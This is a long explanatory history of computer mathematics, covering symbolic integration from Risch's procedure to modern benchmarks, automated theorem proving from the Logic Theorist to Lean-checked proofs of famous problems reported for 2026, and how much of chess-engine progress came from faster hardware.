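3. If a has a denominator that is zero at some point, differentiating makes that denominator one power higher. Nothing in 2xa can cancel the higher power, so the left side cannot equal 1. Therefore a is a polynomial.
4. If a is a polynomial of degree n, then 2xa has degree n + 1 and a′ has a lower degree. The left side therefore has degree n + 1, which is at least 1, and cannot equal the constant 1. If a is zero, the left side is zero. No a works.

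The function e^(x²) has an antiderivative, which mathematicians have named and tabulated, but no combination of the usual functions expresses it. The antiderivative of 2x²e^(x²) can't be expressed that way either. But the sum of the two functions, which is Moses's example, has the antiderivative x·e^(x²). Splitting a sum, one of SAINT's almost always safe transformations, would turn this solvable problem into two unsolvable ones.

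### Risch's procedure

Liouville's theorem gives the form of an answer but no general method for finding v and the u's or showing that they don't exist. In 1916 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that "there is reason to suppose that no such method can be given". Roots made him doubtful, according to *Symbolic Integration Tutorial* (Bronstein, 1998). In 1969 Robert Risch published a procedure for functions built with exponentials and logarithms, and he soon outlined how to extend it to roots.

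The procedure first lists the exponentials and logarithms in the integrand so that each one is built only from x and those before it. It removes any that can be expressed using earlier ones, such as e^(2x) when eˣ is already listed, since e^(2x) is the square of eˣ. It then calls the last one θ and treats the integrand as a fraction of polynomials in θ. The problem then resembles integrating a rational function, except that the coefficients may contain x and the earlier exponentials and logarithms.

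The following examples all have θ = log x, whose derivative is 1/x.

| Integrand | Written with θ | What the procedure finds | Antiderivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(x log² x) | 1/(xθ²) | The squared θ in the denominator must come from differentiating −1/θ | −1/log x |
| 1/(x log x) | 1/(xθ) | c·log θ has the derivative c/(xθ), so c = 1 | log(log x) |
| 1/log x | 1/θ | c·log θ would need c = x, which is not a constant | No elementary one |
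| log x | θ | A polynomial in θ, found by comparing coefficients | x log x − x |

In the last row, the antiderivative can have at most one more power of θ than the integrand, so it has the form b₂θ² + b₁θ + b₀, with b₂ constant. Its derivative is (2b₂/x + b₁′)θ + b₁/x + b₀′. The coefficient of θ must be 1, so b₁′ = 1 − 2b₂/x. Since b₁ must be a rational function, b₂ must be 0, or b₁ would contain a logarithm. So b₁ is x plus a constant. The remaining terms, b₁/x + b₀′, must sum to 0, which makes that constant 0 and b₀ = −x.

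Finding the coefficients is itself an integration problem, or one like it, with one fewer exponential or logarithm. For exponentials, it leads to equations such as a′ + 2xa = 1. The procedure repeats this until only rational functions of x are left, and these always have elementary antiderivatives. If some step has no solution, the original integral has no elementary form. SAINT could not prove that an integral had no elementary form, because when it ran out of transformations to try, one it lacked might still have worked.

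Even rational functions are awkward to integrate if a program uses the partial fractions that students learn. Bronstein writes that the method should not be used in practice, because it requires factoring the denominator completely, which can introduce roots that the answer doesn't need. To integrate 2x/(x² − 2), a student would write it as 1/(x − √2) + 1/(x + √2) and integrate each part. Michael Rothstein and Barry Trager independently found a way to avoid this. For an integrand A/D whose denominator has no repeated factors, their method finds the constants t for which A − tD′ and D have a common factor. Each such t is the coefficient of the logarithm of that common factor. Here A − tD′ is 2x − 2xt, which is zero when t = 1, so the common factor is all of D and the method gives log(x² − 2) without using √2.

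Risch's work grew out of a line of mathematics that went back to Liouville and his contemporary Niels Henrik Abel, more than a century before the first integration program. It did not grow out of SAINT's search. The MIT slides nevertheless present SAINT, SIN and Risch as one progression, in which better knowledge of the subject replaced search and a guaranteed procedure then replaced expertise. They add that the guaranteed procedure takes a lot of computation and that its users can't follow its reasoning. The progression fairly describes how well people understood integration, but nobody could have reached Risch's procedure by adding transformations to SAINT.

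### What a complete procedure assumes

The word "complete" needs care, because in 1966 Daniel Richardson announced a proof that seemed to rule out any such procedure. He considered functions built by arithmetic and substitution from the rational numbers, π, the natural logarithm of 2, eˣ, sin x, cos x and log |x|. He proved that no procedure can decide, for every such function, whether it has an elementary antiderivative. Moses's thesis includes a sketch of the argument.

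It starts from a result of Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. They had shown that no procedure can decide whether every equation Q = 0 of a certain type, with powers of 2 among its terms, has a solution in integers. Since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer, the sum

sin²(πx₁) + … + sin²(πxₙ) + Q²

can be zero for real numbers only if the equation has an integer solution. Richardson adjusted this sum so that near misses would not count, packed all the unknowns into one variable, and used absolute values to cut the result off. This gave him a function M(x) that is zero everywhere if the equation has no solution and equals 1 on some interval if it has one.

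If M is zero everywhere, M(x)·e^(x²) is also zero and integrating it is trivial. If M equals 1 on some interval, the integrand there is e^(x²), which has no elementary antiderivative. A program that could always tell which integrals are elementary could therefore decide whether each of these equations has a solution, which no program can do.

Richardson's result is consistent with Risch's because Richardson's proof needs the absolute value, which Risch's functions do not include. The absolute value comes from log |x|, since |x| = e^(log |x|). Moses reported that some researchers, including Risch, suspected that the integration problem Richardson had proved unsolvable was not properly posed. Most of the difficulty in that problem also comes from deciding whether an expression equals zero, rather than from integration.

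Risch's procedure has to recognize zero too, though only among constants. Suppose the integrand is c·e^(x²), where c = √(5 + 2√6) − √2 − √3. It has an elementary antiderivative only if c is zero. Calculating c to a thousand decimal places would give a thousand zeros but would not prove that the next digit is zero. Squaring √2 + √3 gives 5 + 2√6, so c is exactly zero. Exact methods can settle such questions for roots, but constants that combine exponentials and logarithms are harder. Moses noted that nobody knew whether e + π was rational.

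According to the documentation of FriCAS, a free program with the fullest open implementation of Risch's procedure, no known algorithm handles the constants without extra assumptions. FriCAS relies on Schanuel's conjecture and does not handle relations between roots, like the one in c. The conjecture is an unproved statement about which algebraic relations can hold between numbers and their exponentials.

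Integrands that contain roots are a larger gap. Exponentials and logarithms behave like independent variables, so a fraction that contains them has a definite numerator and denominator. A fraction that contains roots can be written with different denominators, since √x/x and 1/√x are the same function. A program therefore has to choose a suitable form for such fractions before it can begin, and this can take longer than the rest of the calculation.

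FriCAS's developers rewrote parts of its code in 2014, and according to its documentation it should now be complete for functions without roots. Much of the procedure for roots is still unimplemented, especially for integrands that combine roots with exponentials or logarithms. FriCAS reports an error when it reaches a missing part, whereas an unevaluated integral is meant to indicate that no elementary antiderivative exists. Bar-Hillel had wanted translation machines to make the same distinction.

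### How much current software can integrate

Practical integration programs combine several of these approaches. According to *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration* (Desmond, 2026), Mathematica uses pattern matching, tables and a partial version of Risch's procedure. Many systems also include a faster but incomplete method that Moses and others developed in the 1970s. It assumes a form for the answer, differentiates it and solves for the coefficients, much as Edge did. Albert Rich's Rubi follows SIN's approach on a much larger scale, with about 6,700 rules that determine which step to take for each kind of integrand.

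Nasser Abbasi has tested computer algebra systems for years on a growing collection of integrals. In *fyi. independent CAS integration tests, summer 2023 edition now online*, Abbasi (2023) reported results for eight systems on 85,963 integrals. He graded an answer A if it was about as simple as the best one known. The last column gives results from March 2023 on 316 problems from MIT that he had just added to the collection.

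| System | Solved, all integrals | Graded A | Solved, MIT problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematica | 98.2% | 75.3% | 98.7% |
| Rubi | 94.2% | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Maple | 86.6% | 60.5% | 94.3% |
| FriCAS | 80.9% | 50.0% | 96.5% |
| Giac | 59.0% | 38.6% | 91.8% |
| Maxima | 57.3% | 39.7% | 92.4% |
| MuPAD | 57.1% | not graded | 89.6% |
| SymPy | 43.6% | 25.9% | 82.3% |

FriCAS, which has the most complete version of Risch's procedure, comes fourth. One reason is that many of the test integrals have no elementary antiderivative and must be solved in terms of other named functions, which Risch's original procedure does not cover. Another is that FriCAS stopped with an error on 2,017 integrals, or 2.3%, and several of the error messages indicated that the implementation was incomplete. Maxima failed on 4,742 integrals because it requested additional information that the automated test could not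 supply.

The scores also depend on who wrote the questions. *Computer Algebra Independent Integration Tests* (Abbasi, 2025) lists 210 test files for the 2022 edition, 208 of them from Rubi's test suite. In 2021, Rubi solved 99.5% of the integrals and FriCAS 68.7%. The 2022 edition added about 10,000 derivatives of randomly generated elementary functions, contributed by Waldek Hebisch, who works on FriCAS. Rubi's score fell to 94.2% and FriCAS's rose to 79.3%. A participant in the discussion of Abbasi's results pointed out that most of that change came from the new questions. The collection has since grown to 106,812 integrals, according to Desmond.

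Harry Desmond, a cosmologist at the University of Portsmouth, generated every function up to a certain size from a fixed set of operations, differentiated them all, and stored the results. His program integrates a function by looking it up among these derivatives. He then tested other systems on integrals whose answers he already had, so the test did not depend on anyone's choice of questions.

Of a set of 49,538 integrals built with exponentials, logarithms, powers and roots, SymPy solved 95.1% and Mathematica 95.9% within three minutes per attempt. Longer runs with other settings left 232 that neither could solve. FriCAS solved 218 of these, so most of the failures came from gaps in the other programs rather than limits of Risch's procedure. Rubi solved none, since its rules cover the forms found in textbooks.

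Across all his sets, three integrals defeated all six systems he tried: SymPy, Mathematica, Rubi, FriCAS, Maxima and Giac. One of them is

((2x + 1)eˣ + 1) / (2√(x + e⁻ˣ))

and its antiderivative is eˣ√(x + e⁻ˣ). All three combine a square root with an exponential or with xˣ, the kind of mixture for which FriCAS lacks parts of the procedure. They are not deep problems. Desmond writes that a person could guess the answers with a little trial and error and that large language models can find them too.

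Researchers have also applied machine learning to choosing an integration method, which FORM did in SIN using clues that Moses wrote by hand. Desmond cites work by Barket and colleagues in which a trained model predicts which of Maple's many integration routines is likely to succeed on a given integral.

Language models can also propose the antiderivative itself. In Belyy et al.'s (2026) system, a model suggests an answer and conventional software differentiates it. If the derivative doesn't match the integrand, the model gets the result back and tries again. In one example, the first attempt had the wrong sign and the second was correct. The group is testing the system on about 1,500 hard integrals. Checking by differentiation makes it safe to use a model that is often wrong, but no number of failed guesses can show that an integral has no elementary form.

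## Theorem proving: from the Logic Theorist to the Robbins conjecture and machine-checked mathematics

A proof, like an antiderivative, can be hard to find but easy to check. If every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, a simple program can check it without knowing the subject. The Logic Theorist and its successors had to find proofs, and for most of seventy years they did this well only in small areas of logic and algebra. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of several famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.

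### How the Logic Theorist worked backward

The Logic Theorist proved theorems of propositional logic, which deals with statements combined or modified by "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), whatever those statements are about. It worked backward from the formula it had to prove, looking for a connection to the axioms of *Principia Mathematica* or to earlier theorems in the book.

The simplest method was substitution. To prove (p → ¬p) → ¬p, the program could take the axiom (A ∨ A) → A and replace A with ¬p, which gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. *Principia* defines "a implies b" as "not a, or b", so ¬p ∨ ¬p is another way of writing p → ¬p, and the formula is the theorem to be proved.

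If substitution failed, the program tried detachment. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form A → B and then tried to prove A. Theorem 2.45 of *Principia*, ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p, can be proved this way. Replacing r with p and s with p ∨ q in an earlier theorem, (r → s) → (¬s → ¬r), gives (p → (p ∨ q)) → (¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p). That leaves p → (p ∨ q) to prove, which is itself an earlier theorem.

To prove A → C by chaining, the program found a known theorem A → B and took B → C as its new goal, or found a known theorem B → C and tried to prove A → B. Each new goal could lead to further goals, as in SAINT's later search for integrals.

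The Logic Theorist took 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45. After 23 minutes, it had failed to prove theorem 2.31, which regroups "p or (q or r)" as "(p or q) or r". It failed on 14 of the first 52 theorems, mostly because it ran out of time or memory, though Newell, Shaw and Simon knew that at least one theorem was beyond its methods. *The Logic Theorist and its children*, a short history, recounts that one of its 38 proofs was more elegant than Russell and Whitehead's. Newell, Shaw and Simon submitted an article that listed the program as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* evidently declined to publish it.

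### Wang's procedure

Hao Wang thought that these theorems called for a better algorithm. He wrote three programs for an IBM 704 in the summer of 1958 and described them in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). The first one arranged formulas in two lists, left and right. The arrangement holds if at least one formula on the left is false or at least one on the right is true. Here is theorem 2.45 again:

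| Step | Left | Right | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ¬(P ∨ Q) | ¬P | Put the assumption on the left and the conclusion on the right |
| 1 | | ¬P, P ∨ Q | Moved a formula from left to right and dropped its "not" |
| 2 | P | P ∨ Q | Moved a formula from right to left and dropped its "not" |
| 3 | P | P, Q | Split the "or" on the right into its two parts |

P is now on both sides. If P is false, the left has a false formula, and if P is true, the right has a true one, so the theorem holds in every case.

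Each step removes one connective, so the procedure always ends. It also works on formulas that are not theorems. Given (P ∨ Q) → P, the program splits the "or" on the left into two cases. The first has P on both sides, so it holds. The second has Q on the left and P on the right, which gives a counterexample in which Q is true and P is false. Unlike the Logic Theorist, Wang's program was therefore a decision procedure for propositional logic.

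Wang's program proved all of the more than 200 theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia* in about 37 minutes. The proving took less than three minutes, and the rest was spent reading the input and printing the proofs. Newell, Shaw and Simon had argued that an automatic procedure would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang's program proved it in less than a quarter of a second. He objected that they had made heuristics look good by comparing them with a particularly inefficient algorithm. He acknowledged that his own comparison was not entirely fair either, because they were studying a different approach to solving problems and he only wanted proofs.

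Wang's other two programs went beyond the Logic Theorist's task. One generated about 14,000 formulas in an hour and stored about 1,000 of them as nontrivial theorems. He called the result disappointing, because his rules for recognizing a trivial theorem were too crude. The other dealt with predicate (first-order) logic, which adds "every" and "some". In about an hour, it proved about 85% of the more than 150 theorems in the next five chapters.

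Wang then discovered that every predicate-logic theorem in *Principia* belongs to a small class for which a decision procedure exists. This weakens his results as evidence, because most of predicate logic lies outside that class. Even a program that proved every theorem in those chapters might fail on almost anything harder.

### Resolution and the growth of the search

Mathematicians can express most of their subject in first-order logic, but no procedure can determine, for every formula in that logic, whether it is provable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved this independently in 1936. For any computer program, Turing could write a formula that is provable exactly when the program eventually stops. A procedure that decided provability could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and he had shown that no procedure can do that.

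A systematic search will still find a proof of any formula that has one. But if a formula has no proof, the search may run forever, and while it runs, the user cannot tell whether it will find a proof. Wang traced this difficulty to the fact that a proof may need the same assumption several times, and nobody can say in advance how many.

In 1965 the logician John Alan Robinson published resolution, a rule that became the basis of most automatic provers. A program that uses it assumes the opposite of what it wants to prove and looks for a contradiction. It first rewrites everything as clauses, which are lists of alternatives of which at least one must be true. Suppose it has to prove that 12 is even, given that every multiple of 4 is even:

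1. x is not a multiple of 4, or x is even (for every x).
2. 12 is a multiple of 4.
3. 12 is not even.

The third clause negates the goal. Resolution takes two clauses that contradict each other on one point, deletes that point from both and joins what is left. Clauses 1 and 3 conflict if x is 12, so resolving them gives "12 is not a multiple of 4". This conflicts with clause 2, and deleting the conflict leaves an empty clause, with no alternatives. The three clauses cannot all be true, so 12 is even.

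Earlier methods tried values for a variable one after another. Given "x is even" and "12 is not even", Robinson's rule finds the most general substitution that makes them match. He proved that applying this single rule repeatedly will eventually produce a contradiction whenever the clauses are inconsistent.

The search for a proof can take a very long time, because every new clause can combine with all the others. Ten clauses form 45 pairs. If each pair produced a new clause, the program would have 55 clauses after one round, 1,495 after two and over a million after three. Most pairs don't combine, but the growth follows the same pattern. Many of the new clauses are also useless. From "0 is a number" and "if x is a number, so is x + 1", a program can derive that 1, 2, 3 and so on are numbers without getting closer to its goal.

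A chess program can stop its search at a fixed depth and play the move that looks best, but an almost complete proof is useless to a theorem prover. Wang had pointed out that nobody had a clear idea of what an approximate proof would be, so programmers had no obvious equivalent of chess's evaluation function. They relied on crude guides, such as working on short formulas first.

### The Robbins problem

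The best-known success of this approach came in 1996. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, gave the history. A Boolean algebra is a system that obeys the usual laws of "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to define one, where x + y stands for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x":

x + y = y + x

(x + y) + z = x + (y + z)

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

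Herbert Robbins conjectured soon afterward that a slightly simpler equation could replace the third:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Every Boolean algebra satisfies the Robbins equation. The open question was whether Huntington's equation follows from the Robbins equation and the first two equations, which would mean that every system satisfying those three is Boolean. Robbins and Huntington could not find a proof, and neither could the logician Alfred Tarski and his students.

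People narrowed the problem before a program solved it. Larry Wos, of Argonne National Laboratory, suggested looking for extra conditions that would make a Robbins system Boolean. Around 1980 Steve Winker found a very weak condition. He proved by hand, with hints from the laboratory's theorem-proving programs, that a Robbins system is Boolean if it contains two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). It remained to show that every Robbins system contains such a pair.

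William McCune's program EQP started from the opposite assumption, that n(x + y) never equals n(x), and searched for a contradiction. It used a relative of resolution that rewrites part of one equation using another. EQP also treated all orders and groupings of a sum as the same expression, which saved much work because a sum of four different terms can be written in 120 ways.

McCune had to limit the search in other ways, such as by discarding equations above a certain size. One of the heuristics he tried could have blocked every route to a proof, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*. He ran fourteen searches with different settings, each lasting several days, about five weeks of computing in all. The successful one took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory and ended on 10 October 1996.

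McCune wrote that proofs found by programs are always questionable. EQP could not yet write out its reasoning in enough detail to check, so he used its proof to guide another prover, Otter, to a proof of the same theorem. Otter recorded every step, and a third program, simple enough for people to inspect, checked the record. He checked Winker's results the same way. In *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras*, Grabowski (2001) later formalized the theorem in Mizar, a system for writing proofs that a computer can check.

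### Why EQP's success did not spread

The Robbins problem suited a search program unusually well because it can be stated in three short equations, and a proof needs no definitions or results from elsewhere in mathematics. A participant in a 1996 mailing-list discussion, *breakthrough in AI*, placed it on the fringe between mathematics proper and mathematical logic.

Most theorems are about objects such as prime numbers, curves or continuous functions, which mathematicians define in terms of other objects. Proofs of these theorems draw on hundreds of earlier results and often use induction, which shows that a statement holds for 0 and carries over from each number to the next. EQP handled only equations, so it could not express most of these theorems. A prover for full first-order logic could express them, but every earlier result it received made the search grow faster. Proofs also often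 depend on an idea that appears nowhere in the theorem's statement, such as a helpful intermediate result, and preferring short formulas did not particularly help a search find it.

In 1996, someone also had to translate a theorem into formal logic before a program could try to prove it, and people had translated only a small part of mathematics.

### Proof assistants and learned search

Wang had suggested preparing with an easier task, using machines to formalize known proofs. He thought this might lead to mechanical checks of new results, "comparable to the debugging of a program". Proof assistants such as Mizar and Lean do this job. Lean began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying software, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A user writes a proof in Lean's language, and a small part of the program, the kernel,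 checks every step against the rules of logic. Volunteers have built Mathlib, a large library of formal definitions and theorems for Lean.

Lean users usually work backward, using commands that replace the current goal with simpler ones. One of the most common, "apply", does the same thing as the Logic Theorist's detachment method. If the goal is B and the library contains A → B, the command changes the goal to A.

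Lean also let AI researchers check proofs automatically, so Google DeepMind could train a prover, AlphaProof, much as it had trained AlphaZero. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaProof learned. A language model translated about a million problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, into Lean, producing a training set of 80 million formal problems. A mistranslated problem could still be useful practice, because Lean checks proofs against the statement as written. AlphaProof used a network to guide its search, as AlphaZero had, and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. When it could not solve a problem, it generated variants and trained on those before trying again.

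In 2024 AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that two later systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. But competition problems have known solutions, so solving them is weak evidence that a system can do research.

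An early claim that AI had solved open problems was mistaken. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had only found published solutions he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports.

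Three months later, a similar claim about a different Erdős problem, number 728, was correct. GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an informal argument, and Harmonic's Aristotle system turned it into a complete Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously, with no earlier solution known at the time.

Later systems also reduced the work of checking proofs. *LeanMarathon* (2026) tested a system that translated the main results of two research papers on Erdős problems into Lean, which required proving 258 lemmas and theorems.

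Some of the new proofs came without formal search. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best. An internal OpenAI model disproved this. The company described it as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

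### Checked proofs and unchecked claims in late 2026

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One is whether the Navier–Stokes equations for a moving fluid can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that they can, with a Lean version. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and, in finite time, produces a singularity, a point where the equations fail. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), up to 10,000 copies of OpenAI's model worked on the problem at once for about 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17.

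Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people still have to check that this is the statement they care about. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A textbook formula copied without allowing for this can mean something different and be much easier to prove. A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported a finding by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues that the Navier–Stokes code does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen still thinks the code proves the result.

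On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

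A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the remaining manuscripts because one had a sign error and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

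One of OpenAI's main claims was that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, never equals zero where the real part of its input exceeds 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is the stronger claim that every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis, developed with the company's model Claude. That proof also established OpenAI's weaker claim, but it did not show that OpenAI's argument was sound.

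Alpöge's proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, on four grounds:

1. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not an easier one.
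4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the exported proof.

McCune took the same precaution in 1996 by having a simple, separate program check Otter's proof. Sutherland also ran his own check and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

| Result | Announced | Checked | Not checked, or still open |
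|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean proof | The argument in the written paper |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | 6 October | Lean proofs of about 42% of the main results | Most of the others |
| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis (OpenAI) | 26 October | Lean proof; five physicists confirmed that its statement fits the problem | The 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released by mid-November; the second half of the prize problem, known as the mass gap |
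| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November | Lean proof and statement | An explanation that people can follow |
| Breakdown of Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with AI) | 20 November | Nothing by outsiders as of late November | The whole proof, including a numerical certificate still to be released |

The Yang–Mills entry comes from Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, and the last entry comes from the Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* and *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

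A Lean proof does not automatically earn the prize. The Clay institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do about Alpöge's proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

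### How far machines have mastered theorem proving

If mastery means having a procedure that decides every case, computers mastered propositional logic in the 1950s but can never master first-order logic, because Church and Turing proved that no such procedure exists for it. Better models and faster computers can still bring more provable theorems within practical reach.

It is harder to judge whether AI systems outperform the best mathematicians, because nobody has compared the two on the same set of open problems. AI systems have now proved statements that specialists had failed to prove for decades, and in the case of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. But these successes are selected, since OpenAI has not published the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. In September it tried the model on all six remaining Millennium Problems and reported solving one. The physicist Edward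 Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, guesses that a proof of the mass gap is "pretty far off".

People also contributed to some of the results. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude supplied key steps that he had not yet mastered. Before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's software among other tools. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen their unpublished work, but could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

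The third standard, routine use, has been met for checking proofs but not yet for mathematics as a whole. Machines can confirm 17 million lines in a day, while mathematicians cannot read the written proofs quickly enough and find some of them unintelligible. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and told a colleague that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". "Partial mastery" therefore still fits, but for different reasons than in 1996, when EQP covered a tiny part of mathematics. The new systems cover most of it, but their success rate is unknown, and people still have to do much of the work of understanding the results.

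Recent failures were also a poor guide. In August 2026, Claude was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, though according to Anthropic it produced a partial result about the zeros. Three months later, it helped prove the full hypothesis.

Recent systems use formal languages and mechanical checking from the tradition of *Principia*, Wang and McCune, and Lean's backward steps resemble the Logic Theorist's. The early programs lacked a good way to choose the next step. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote rules for choosing it, and McCune adjusted settings between runs. AlphaProof and the language models learned to choose steps from enormous numbers of examples, as Go programs had learned which moves to consider.

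Wang had hoped for "methods of buying originality with plodding", and running 10,000 copies of a model for 88 hours involves a great deal of plodding. But OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimated that finding its solutions to ten other research problems, through search with learned guidance, would have cost only about $2,000 in total at the company's public prices.

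## How much of the progress came from faster hardware

Between the first successes on these problems and their mastery, computers became much faster and the programs also changed. To help separate the two effects, researchers can measure the gain from running the same program on a newer computer, or from running a different program on the same computer. Chess suits both experiments because Elo ratings put all programs on the same scale and many old programs still run.

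### Why each rating point costs more computing

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, cites an estimate that a chess program must run about six times as fast to search one ply deeper. Ken Thompson's experiments with Belle suggested that an extra ply was worth about 200 rating points, at least for programs rated below 2000. Together, these figures convert speed into strength:

points per doubling of speed = 200 × log 2 / log 6 ≈ 77

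A program that searches N positions reaches a depth proportional to log N, so each doubling of speed adds the same number of plies. Ten doublings, which make a computer about 1,000 times as fast, would add about 770 rating points. Gaining another 770 would take a computer a million times as fast as the original. Steady gains in strength therefore require exponential growth in computing speed.

### Estimates from past ratings

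Chess programs improved by about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and Katja Grace found the evidence consistent with hardware accounting for about half of that gain. She called the estimates very noisy. In 2008, for example, a Swedish rating list moved its programs to computers with processors twice as fast and four times as many cores, and the average rating rose by 120 points. After allowing for the extra cores and a newer operating system, she could attribute at most 30 points to the doubled processor speed, whereas chess programmers usually estimate that a doubling adds 60.

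Software also improved. On equivalent hardware, version 4.1 of the chess program Rybka was about 200 points stronger than version 1.1, the best program of 2006.

Grace estimated that Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades, again with roughly half of the progress from hardware. A Go program that used random playouts beat a copy of itself with half the computing power about 65% of the time, a gap of roughly 100 rating points, and the gain shrank with further doublings. The choice of program also mattered. In one experiment, the weaker program FatMan needed 1,024 playouts a move to match MoGo with 64.

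Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, attributed a larger share of the progress in chess to computing power. They fitted a line to the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 against the logarithm of computing power, and did the same for Go programs since 1990.

| Game | Programs in the fit | Rating gain per tenfold increase in computing | Equivalent per doubling | Variation in ratings explained |
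|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 | 73 | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 | 74 | 49% |

The chess figure is close to the 77 points calculated above, and to the Deep Blue team's own planning estimate of 200 points per tenfold increase. But explaining 88% of the variation does not mean that hardware caused 88% of the progress. If faster computers add exactly 20 points every year and better programming adds another 20, ratings rise in perfect step with computing power. The fit would then explain 100% of the variation, although hardware produced only half of the gain. The estimated gain per doubling would also be twice the true gain from hardware.

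Neil Thompson and his colleagues argue that computing power caused the improvement. They point out that engineers had tested its effect directly and that organizations had paid heavily for more of it. These are good reasons to think computing helped, but they do not separate its contribution from that of software. The paper describes computing's share as implicitly including the algorithm changes needed to use the added power.

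### Swapping programs and computers

A direct test avoids this problem, but the result depends on which program and computer it starts from. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Paul Christiano, 2021) proposed running the test both ways. The first test measures by what factor the new program can reduce computing and still match the old program on the old computer. The second measures by what factor the old program must increase computing to match the new program on the new computer. If the second factor is much larger, part of the apparent software progress is adaptation to bigger computers and would have been of little use on earlier ones.

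In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. In the reverse test, Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 with about one thirtieth of the computing. These ratios are almost equal, so adapting the engine to bigger computers seems to have mattered little over those eight years, although the second ratio rests on only ten games.

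Affordable processors became about eight times as fast over the same period. Giving Stockfish 3 that much more computing power added 189 points to its rating, half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on an independent rating list. The Stockfish developers measured a gap of 631 points by playing versions against each other, and by that measure hardware's share is 30%.

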